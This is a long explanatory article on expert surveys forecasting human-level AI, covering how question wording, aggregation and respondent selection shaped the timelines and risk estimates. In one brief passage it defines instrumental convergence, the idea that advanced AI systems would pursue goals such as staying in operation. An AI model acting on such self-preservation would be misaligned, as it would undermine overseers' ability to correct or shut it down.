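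The difference in audience explains only part of this gap, because the questions also differed. Bainbridge asked about machines equivalent to the human brain, while the AGI-09 estimate of 2040 was for machines that can hold a conversation. Only Müller and Bostrom asked several audiences the same question at about the same time. Their AGI group's 50% year was ten years earlier than that of the Greek researchers or the most cited authors. This ten-year difference is a better estimate of the effect of an AGI audience than the 45 years between AGI-09 and Bainbridge, although it covers only people willing to answer.

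AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect AGI researchers to name early dates. Optimists are more likely to join the project, as in AI generally, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers work on the problem most directly, so they may know something that others don't. The polls can't show whether optimism or knowledge explains the early dates. The AGI group also had different ideas about how to reach human-level AI. In that group, 46% thought that whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software, might be among the approaches that contributed most, compared with none of the most cited authors.

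Respondents' professions seem to have affected their answers less than their interest in the subject did. At the Winter Intelligence conference, philosophers, AI researchers and other academics gave similar answers. Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), called the respondents a "self selected group" in *When will we get our robot overlords?* and remarked that people who answer this kind of survey seem to share a fairly similar mental model. The Thessaloniki results fit this pattern. The theorists at that conference had a reputation for scepticism, but those who replied gave a median of 2048, two years earlier than the technical researchers.

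### Hanson's question

Starting around 2012, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past 20 years. He did not ask when AI would reach human level. According to AI Impacts, about half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. Excluding subfields where machines had already passed people, all but one of the answers were below 10%.

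A subfield that covers 10% of the distance to human-level AI every 20 years would need 200 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 5% would need 400. Most other polls from these years put human-level AI about 25 to 40 years away.

Much of the difference comes from assuming a steady pace. If a subfield covered its first 10% in the past 20 years, the remaining 90% takes another 180 years at the same pace. If the pace doubles every 20 years, the subfield covers 20% in the next 20 years and 40% in the 20 after that, and it reaches 100% in about 48 years. Someone who expects progress to speed up could therefore tell Hanson "10%" and tell Müller and Bostrom "2060" without contradiction. Hanson did ask about acceleration, and only one of the six experts who answered had seen any. But they were describing the past, and they may not have expected the same pace to continue for the 200 years extrapolated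 from their answers.

Hanson asked researchers about past progress in their own subfields, which they know more about than future progress. Asking about the past should also reduce the effect of optimism about one's own project. But nobody can say what fraction of the way to human-level ability a subfield has come without knowing the total distance. Asking about each subfield separately also leaves out the possibility that one general method could advance many of them at once. The 2016 survey of conference authors included similar questions and, at a glance, did not produce such long timelines, although AI Impacts says that nobody has analysed those answers carefully. Because Hanson's result rests on only about ten informal conversations, it is better evidence that the form of a question matters than that human-level AI is centuries away.

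### How many AI researchers answered

Only two groups in all these polls came from lists of AI researchers that were not compiled around an interest in human-level AI: 26 members of the Greek association and 29 of the most cited authors. Both groups had a median of 2050. AI@50 included eminent researchers, but no one can now separate their votes from the students'. The evidence from this period about what ordinary AI researchers thought is therefore limited to 55 answers, all from one small country or from the field's most senior figures.

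Those 55 answers still support a modest conclusion. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that the idea of human-level AGI "just around the corner" was no longer a fringe belief, but a poll of 21 people at an AGI conference could hardly establish that. The poll of the 100 most cited authors is better evidence. Even if all 71 who did not reply were complete sceptics, at least about a dozen of the 100 saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050. The true number could be far higher, but the poll does not show by how much.

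Several of the polls put human-level AI near the middle of the century, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because some of the same people may have answered each time. Müller and Bostrom noted a significant overlap between the people at AGI-09 and those at the Winter Intelligence conference. Some of the organizers were also the same. Goertzel helped run the polls at both AGI-09 and AGI-11, and Bostrom helped run the polls of 2011 and 2012–13.

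The polls also don't show whether researchers were changing their minds. Between 2009 and 2013 the 50% year went from 2040 to 2050, then to 2035, then back to 2040, but the audience and the question changed each time. The closest to a repeat were the polls at the 2009 and 2012 AGI conferences. The median 50% year was 2040 in both, so the expected wait fell from 31 years to 28. But the 2009 question was about passing the Turing test and the 2012 one was about doing most professions, which is probably harder. If so, AGI researchers may have come to expect the same achievement sooner than in 2009, though the two polls can't show by how much.

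## Surveys of conference authors from 2016 onward

By 2013, surveys had collected only 55 responses from AI researchers who had not been selected for an interest in human-level AI. A single survey in 2016 collected 352. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran it with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and has published results for every wave except 2024.

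### Inviting every recent author

The 2016 team invited researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so the two author lists cover many of the people doing the work. The lists are public, and researchers get onto them by publishing, whatever their views on the distant future. The invitation didn't mention the survey's content, so people with strong views had less reason to reply, or to refuse, than in the earlier polls.

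Of the 1,634 authors the team contacted, 352 responded, according to the paper's text, but its table comparing respondents with non-respondents includes 406 respondents. The paper doesn't explain the extra 54, who may have started the questionnaire but answered little of it.

Many of these researchers were early in their careers, with a median of six years in the field, whereas the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll were older than the average academic. Publishing a machine learning paper also doesn't show that someone has thought about when machines will match people. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the opening page warns that many questions involve substantial uncertainty, asks for "current best guesses" and estimates that the survey will take 12 minutes.

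The list also left out much of AI beyond machine learning, but this seems to have made little difference to the main result. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked a broader group an almost identical question. The median year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 in the 2016 survey.

### Two definitions of human-level AI

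The 2016 team made Müller and Bostrom's definition more demanding, partly because they feared that earlier respondents had taken the original to mean a fairly low level of performance. In the new version, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

Respondents were to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. They were also to "think feasibility, not adoption", so their dates were for when someone could build such machines, which might be long before employers bought them. Finally, they were to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption.

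A smaller group answered about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do any job better than people and at lower cost. They first gave dates for automating four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and finally gave a date for all occupations. Grace and colleagues sorted the "last occupation" answers from 2023 into categories. The largest was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56, possibly because researchers find it harder to imagine machines doing their own jobs than other people's.

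In every wave respondents put FAOL more than 60 years after HLMI, a gap that the surveyors have not been able to explain.

### Splitting respondents at random

Most of the earlier polls differed in both their respondents and their questions. The 2016 team isolated the effect of the question by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of it. Random groups should hold much the same views on average, so any large gap between their answers must come from the question.

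The surveys asked most respondents about HLMI and the rest about FAOL. Half of each group got a fixed-probabilities question, which names a chance (10%, 50% or 90%) and asks how many years it will take to reach it. The other half got a fixed-years question, which names a period, such as 20 years, and asks for the chance that the milestone will arrive within it. Each person got the same form of question throughout to avoid confusion. The table shows the median answers from 2016, as reported in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

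| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance (fixed-probabilities) | Chance within 20 years (fixed-years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 10% |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 90 | 0.01% |

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the median answer by 50 years in one column and by a factor of a thousand in the other. Answers also depended on whether the question asked for a number of years or a probability. Respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have an even chance of arriving gave a median answer of 40 years, but others asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%.

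The team could not say which form was more accurate, so their aggregate forecast weights the two equally. All the headline dates from the series come from forecasts made this way.

Only the fixed-probabilities answers can be compared with the earlier polls, which used the same format. In those polls, the median year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance fell between 2035 and 2050. In the 2016 survey it was 2057. AI Impacts found the later date surprising after several years of rapid progress in machine learning, but less so given the 2016 survey's stricter definition of human-level AI. The groups surveyed also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether anyone had become more sceptical.

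Random splitting means that fewer people answer each question. Only 97 people answered about FAOL in 2016, so each form of the question had around 50 respondents, and the 0.01% in the table is the median answer from one such group.

### What stayed the same between waves

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | 3 May to 28 June | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
| People invited | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | Authors at six venues in 2022 |
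| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2022 team wrote to only half of the authors because they were sharing the email addresses with another survey. In 2023 they added two machine learning venues, the ICLR conference and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They began sending a pre-announcement on 5 October, but most people received the questionnaire on 15 October and had nine days to answer.

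The definitions of HLMI and FAOL, the two forms of question and nearly all the other wording stayed the same. In 2016 the fixed-years question about HLMI should have used periods of 10, 20 and 50 years, like the other questions, but a typing error changed 50 to 40. Grace and colleagues kept the 40 in both later waves so that the answers would remain comparable.

Later surveys updated some task descriptions and added new questions, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also records changes to "the order and flow of the questions". The 2016 results suggest that earlier questions can affect later answers, so changing the order could change the answers even where the wording is identical.

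The 2022 survey used the same rule for choosing people as the 2016 survey, but most of the eligible authors were new. The 738 respondents in 2022 were 17% of those contacted, which implies about 4,300 invitations. These went to half of the eligible authors, so the full list had roughly 8,700 names. The 2016 team had contacted 1,634 people, so at most about a fifth of the authors eligible in 2022 could have been on the 2016 list.

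The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues also went to authors at the two original conferences. It is not part of the series because Zhang and colleagues reworded or altered many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

### The combined forecasts

| Aggregate forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, 10% year | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
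| HLMI, 50% year | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% year | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% year | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2016 survey's forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 122 years, or 2138. Some accounts give 2136, including one passage in the later paper by Grace and colleagues, though that paper's table has 2138. The 2136 date probably comes from the abstract of the 2016 paper, where the team rounded 122 years to 120.

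The most quoted row, the 50% year for HLMI, barely changed between 2016 and 2022 and then moved 13 years earlier. The first change means very little. Grace and colleagues originally reported the 2022 survey's date as 2059, and small changes to their code and data cleaning moved it to 2060, a shift as large as the one between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The dates in the other three rows, by contrast, moved later between 2016 and 2022, by 4 years for the 10% year of HLMI, 14 for the 10% year of FAOL and 26 for the 50% year of FAOL. A reader who saw only the FAOL rows would conclude that researchers had become more sceptical. In 2023 all four dates moved earlier.

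From 2016 to 2023, the year given a 50% chance moved 14 years earlier for HLMI and 22 years earlier for FAOL, while both 10% years moved slightly later. The curves therefore became steeper, with the HLMI forecast taking 36 years to rise from 10% to 50% in the 2016 survey and 20 years in the 2023 survey. Individual researchers may have become surer of their own dates, or fewer of them may have given very distant ones, and the averaged curve would look the same in either case.

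Measured in years from each survey, the date by which the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. For full automation of labor (FAOL), it was 122, 142 and 93 years away. The 10% dates also moved closer between 2016 and 2023, from 9 years away to 4 for HLMI and from 20 to 14 for FAOL.

### How widely researchers disagreed

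An aggregate forecast can give a date that few respondents would have given themselves. The 2016 forecast gave full automation of labour (FAOL) a 10% chance within 20 years, by 2036. But the median respondent to the fixed-years question gave it a 0.01% chance within 20 years, and the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question didn't expect the chance to reach 10% for 50 years. Most respondents evidently thought FAOL by 2036 was very unlikely. For the average to reach 10%, the rest must have put the chance far higher, probably near 20%.

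The same thing happened with HLMI. The aggregate forecast reached a 10% chance after nine years, while the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question said 15 years, and the median respondent to the fixed-years question gave a 1% chance within ten. The 10% years in the table above therefore depend heavily on a minority who thought human-level AI might come very soon. That minority could be right, and a policymaker may want to know it exists, but "researchers see a 10% chance by 2025" would have been a misleading summary of most answers.

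The largest known difference in forecasts was between respondents educated in different regions. In 2016, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave an aggregate forecast of 30 years until HLMI, compared with 74 years for those who took it in North America. In 2023, respondents from Asian universities still expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

Experience explained much less of the variation in forecasts. In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and in the 2023 survey, neither time in the field nor citations had a significant effect. The most established researchers also disagreed with one another.

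Many respondents underestimated how much they disagreed with one another. In 2016, more than half guessed that they differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. In 2023, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot".

On graphs, the band of uncertainty around the 2023 forecast is narrower than the one around the 2022 forecast. Grace and colleagues point out that this reflects the larger sample, not growing agreement. With 1,714 answers they could estimate the average view more precisely, but individual views remained far apart.

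### Hanson's question on a larger scale

The surveys also used a third way to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, based on Robin Hanson's idea of asking researchers about past progress in their own area. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. Hanson's informal conversations with about ten people had implied that human-level AI was centuries away. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL.

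If a researcher has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks the field has covered a quarter of the distance to human-level performance in that time, the rest will take 15 more years at the same pace. The formula printed by Grace and colleagues divides the years worked by the fraction covered, which gives 20 years, counted from when the researcher started. If they did not then subtract the years already worked, the median wait from 2023 would be a few years shorter than 19 years.

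The gap between Hanson's result and this one is probably due in large part to the different periods people were looking back on. Hanson asked about the previous 20 years, whereas the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years, when progress was unusually fast. Only one of Hanson's experts had noticed any acceleration, but 67% of ESPAI respondents in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023 said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. If the pace keeps rising, the 19-year figure is too high.

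The projection still doesn't give a date for human-level AI. Some respondents work in areas defined by a method, such as reinforcement learning, and human-level ability is hard to define for a method. No one knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do every task. The projection is best read as a rough check, and it fits the HLMI dates much better than the FAOL dates.

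### Between the 2022 and 2023 waves

The 2022 wave closed on 3 August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Over the next year, OpenAI released GPT-4, Google released Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Later that spring, many prominent researchers signed a short statement from the Center for AI Safety on the risk of human extinction from AI.

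Governments were also taking up AI regulation, but some of the best-known steps came too late to affect the answers. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, six days after the survey closed.

These events may have brought the dates forward, but the survey can't confirm it. Respondents did not say why they chose their dates, and nobody ran a wave in, say, October 2022 or February 2023 that could separate the effect of the chatbots from that of the letters. Anything that happened in the fourteen months between the two surveys could be the reason.

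Forecasts can also move a long way without an obvious trigger. The 50% year for FAOL moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, even though most respondents in both surveys thought progress in their own area had sped up. Part of that change may be chance, since only 97 people answered in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The 2023 shift in HLMI forecasts rests on many more answers, and it appears even among people who got the fixed-years question, which tends to produce later dates. They put the 50% chance 34 years away, sooner than the 2022 combined forecast. Predictions for 32 specific tasks moved much less, by one year on average.

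### The unpublished 2024 wave

Another survey could show whether the earlier dates respondents gave in 2023 lasted after the novelty of ChatGPT wore off. AI Impacts ran one in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results as of 6 December 2026.

A forum post by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked for surveys more recent than the 2023 one. Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace posted on 31 October 2025, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". The 2023 results had come out as a preprint within three months of the survey's close.

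The FAQ gives a few details of the 2024 wave but no forecasts. The team wrote to tens of thousands of people and included a link for them to explain why they declined, which 12 did. AI Impacts has not explained the delay. The latest dates from the series are still 2047 and 2116, based on what researchers expected in October 2023.

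## What researchers said human-level AI would do

Pollsters have asked what human-level AI would do for as long as they have asked when it would arrive. Michie's 1972 poll included a question about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. According to Michie's summary, quoted by AI Impacts, about half of respondents called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

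At most 67 people replied, so each of the two main camps had about 30 members or fewer. Respondents described the risk in words rather than numbers, so their answers are hard to compare with later ones. Someone who put the risk at 5% could have called it negligible because it was unlikely, or substantial because so much was at stake. But the worry was clearly common among the people Michie surveyed in the early 1970s.

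### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

In their surveys of conference authors, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point. They then asked respondents to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority.

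| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Researchers' median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. The median was still 20% when Zhang and colleagues asked conference authors about the same five outcomes in 2019, so the fall probably came later, although that survey's definition of HLMI was easier to meet. ChatGPT can't have caused the fall, because the 2022 survey closed before its release.

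Medians tend to stay the same when people answer in round numbers, which may be why the 5% median for an extremely bad outcome looks like the most stable result in the series. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%, so the median fell among the 20% in between, most of whom presumably answered 5%. In 2022, 48% gave it at least 10%. If about a dozen more of that year's 559 respondents had done so, the median would have doubled to 10%.

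The mean probability that respondents gave to catastrophe fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. In the same fourteen months, the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. The lower probability of catastrophe may not mean that they felt reassured, since the mean probability of extreme outcomes, including good ones, fell slightly overall.

Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Bao and colleagues found a similar mixture when they sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit each saw in AI, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The largest group, 41%, saw a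 lot of both.

Grace and colleagues also asked how quickly the world would change after HLMI. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance of machines becoming vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The 60% figure had been 50% in 2016, and the other three were unchanged. Expectations about what would follow HLMI therefore hardly changed between the two surveys, although the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved by 14 years.

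### More priority for safety research

The share of surveyed researchers who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but a rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. The further two-point rise in 2023 could easily be due to chance.

Respondents judged how much to prioritize safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", so the same answer can mean different things in different years. Someone who wanted a fixed amount of safety research would switch from "more" to "about the same" once society was doing that amount. If the field grew between surveys, the rising share of respondents who answered "more" understates how far opinion moved.

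The definition of safety research was also broad, covering any AI-related research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. A researcher who worried about biased hiring software but thought extinction absurd could therefore want more safety research. In 2023, half the respondents saw an extra example about bias, which didn't affect the results.

Respondents also rated one specific safety problem as more important and more difficult in 2023 than in 2016. They read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system would carry out people's requests to the letter, even when the result is not what they intended. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable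 to work on today than other problems, so their concern may not have changed what they would choose to study.

### Did the wording steer the answers?

In early 2024, news outlets reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from people who had received the survey behind that figure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected to having to assume that HLMI would be built, which some researchers doubt. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

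Other questions in the 2023 survey help test both complaints. Each respondent also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What might cause it | Share giving at least a 10% chance |
| --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 51% |
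| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 41% |

None of these questions included an instruction to assume HLMI, yet all three shares are higher than the 38% from the question that did, so the assumption doesn't seem to have produced the worry. Naming a mechanism didn't reduce the worry either. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, but the group asked only about loss of control gave slightly higher answers. The four-point gap could be chance, but consistent answers to the narrower question would have been lower.

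AI Impacts replied to critics in its FAQ on the survey's methods. Each respondent answered two questions about outcomes such as human extinction. The survey used four wordings, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. Half the respondents had rated everyday risks such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. These checks make it unlikely that one phrase produced the 5% figure. But they can't detect a bias shared by all four wordings, which all mention human extinction.

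According to the FAQ, nobody knows what respondents were picturing. Some wrote in about other disasters, and AI Impacts thinks the probability they placed on literal extinction may be low. Headlines about AI wiping out humanity therefore went further than the data. In 2023, 55% of respondents also said that concerns about future risks from AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research.

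### Five percent or one in 15 million

A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller, when it asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

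Neither the post nor AI Impacts, which discusses the same result, identifies the respondents as AI researchers. AI Impacts leaves open whether people with strong quantitative training would show the effect. The test is evidence about how people answer questions on very small risks, and it can't be used to correct the conference authors' 5%.

The "1 in X" version also showed respondents examples of unlikely events, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Anyone who thought extinction much less likely than that would have to give a number far above 300,000, and the median answer made extinction 50 times less likely than death by lightning. A percentage scale encourages higher estimates, because people tend to think of whole numbers between 0 and 100. One of the researchers behind the institute's expert panel replied to the post that this was a problem of measuring low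 probabilities, distinct from the wider effect of how a question is phrased.

AI Impacts argues that its respondents did mean something like 5%. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt they had to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents wrote 10% or more, and it is unlikely that they all meant tiny chances. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to the others' or somewhat higher.

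These are good reasons to doubt that researchers wrote 5% and meant one in a million. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that many respondents had no figure in mind and chose one to suit the scale they were given. Giving the "1 in X" version to a random half of a sample of conference authors would show whether the scale affects the answers.

Questions that ask for percentages can also produce lower estimates. Karger and colleagues, who reported the format test, had asked specialists and superforecasters in 2022 for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, according to Grace and colleagues.

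### Questions without probabilities

In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues cite the result that 36% of the 327 respondents agreed and 64% disagreed. These respondents seem less worried than those in the 2023 conference-author survey, even though that survey asked about extinction, which is a higher bar.

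The two results may be closer than they look, because "plausible" doesn't refer to a fixed probability. Someone who sees a 5% chance of disaster could reasonably call it plausible or not. If the two groups held the same views, the language researchers were using "plausible" to mean a chance of roughly 10% or more, which is the chance 38% of the 2023 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome. The language researchers may also just have been less worried.

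O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, thought that asking researchers for forecasts hid their uncertainty and left no room for concerns the pollsters hadn't anticipated. In June and July 2024 they surveyed researchers who had written AI papers on a preprint server and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked one open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and jobs with 7.1%. Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%.

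Karanam, the survey's main coder, concluded from this in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers mostly weren't concerned. The figures show that few researchers put extinction first, but they don't show how likely researchers thought it was. A researcher who thinks AI is already flooding elections with false stories, and who sees a 5% chance of extinction later, could easily answer "misinformation".

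The ranking also depends on how the coders defined the categories. "Alignment and control" got 4.0%, "advanced AI" 2.0% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. Together with existential risk, they total at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Merging the categories about misuse and overuse gives nearly 25%, so everyday harms stay well ahead whether or not the categories are merged.

The conference-author survey is consistent with this ordering. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, ahead of the manipulation of public opinion with 79%. Respondents did not have to choose among the scenarios, and more than 30% said the same of every one, including those in which AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful.

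Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the London respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought them roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. O'Donovan and colleagues compare these results with a 2023 survey of the British public, in which 28% thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

### Knowing the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, most of them academic researchers. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. A survey that included only one of the statements could have made the field look worried or sceptical, depending on which one it used.

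Many respondents didn't know the arguments for concern. Field found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with quite different aims would probably share some intermediate goals, including staying in operation. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the idea, but this can't be right, since the remaining 37% knew at least a little about it.

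The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. The evidence for this is thin, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About ten respondents were AI safety researchers, most recruited through a fellowship, and they were bound to be both familiar and concerned. In the much larger survey of conference authors, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or only somewhat higher probabilities of disaster.

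### How fast to go

Despite their fears, researchers were divided on whether AI development should slow down. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. In the 2024 London survey, according to Tech Brew, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. Field asked when people should build AI that beats the best human scientists at research, and 23% of respondents chose as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never.

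These figures can't show a trend because each question used a different standard. For example, a researcher who wanted somewhat faster progress than in 2023 could still have opposed going as quickly as possible.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of researchers agreed, because only supporters sign a petition. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, which is a weaker demand than asking for a slowdown.

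## Check what was asked

A reader with two survey figures that disagree should start by putting the two questions side by side. A difference on any of these five points can move a date by years:

- How good do the machines have to be? Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that match a typical human, while the conference-author surveys ask about machines that do better than human workers.
- How much work do they have to cover? "Most professions" leaves out many jobs that "every task" includes. The 2011 Winter Intelligence survey asked only about cognitive tasks, so a machine with no hands could have met its definition.
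- Does cost matter? HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers, while Müller and Bostrom's definition doesn't mention cost.
- Does the question concern the year when machines could do the work, or the year when employers will actually use them?
- What do respondents have to assume? Kruel told interviewees to assume favourable political and economic conditions, and the HLMI question assumes no major disruption to science.

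A harder milestone can't arrive before an easier one that it includes, so a difference in wording can often explain a change in only one direction. In the 2011 survey, which covered virtually all cognitive tasks, the median year given for a 50% chance was 2050. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the raw answers for AI Impacts, reports that the median answer to the same form of question about HLMI in 2023 was 20 years, or 2043. HLMI covers every task and has to be cheaper than people, so the stricter wording should have produced a later date and can't explain one seven years earlier. But this reasoning assumes that respondents read definitions and take them literally, and the 2023 survey gives good reason to doubt that they do.

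### Every task or every occupation

In the conference-author surveys, the year given for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was much later than the year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, even though machines that can do every task should be able to fill every occupation.

The gap also appears in forecasts for single occupations. The 2023 forecasts put the full automation of both surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI. One random group therefore expected machines to be able to do every task, presumably including surgery, before the other group expected them to be able to replace surgeons. The survey also asked when a machine could take a one-sentence research question, run a study and write a paper fit for a leading machine learning conference. Respondents expected this before HLMI, but expected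 the full automation of AI researchers after it.

In *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a former AI Impacts employee reviewed the candidate explanations and found none completely satisfactory.

The former employee's best guess is that people disagree about what a "task" is. Respondents may picture something narrow and well specified, whereas an occupation also brings vague expectations and broad responsibilities. Or they may think of tasks as mental work and of occupations as including physical work. Grace and colleagues raised the second possibility in their 2024 preprint, based on their experience of testing the questions, but the 2025 journal version leaves it out. Physical work can't be the whole explanation, because respondents expected AI researcher to be the last of the questionnaire's four jobs to be automated, and that job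 involves very little manual work.

Earlier questions may also have affected the answers. Before the FAOL group reached the question about all occupations, they had dated the four jobs and then the occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just put the last occupation 80 years away can't sensibly put all occupations 60 years away. People who got the HLMI question had not set themselves a minimum in this way. The LessWrong post adds that first dating four fairly easy tasks may have led them to give earlier dates for HLMI. That can't be right for 2022, when the gap was widest, because the questionnaire AI Impacts published for that year has HLMI in the first of seven parts and the tasks in the fifth. The last-occupation question also can't explain why the surgeon came after HLMI, since respondents had already dated the surgeon when they reached it.

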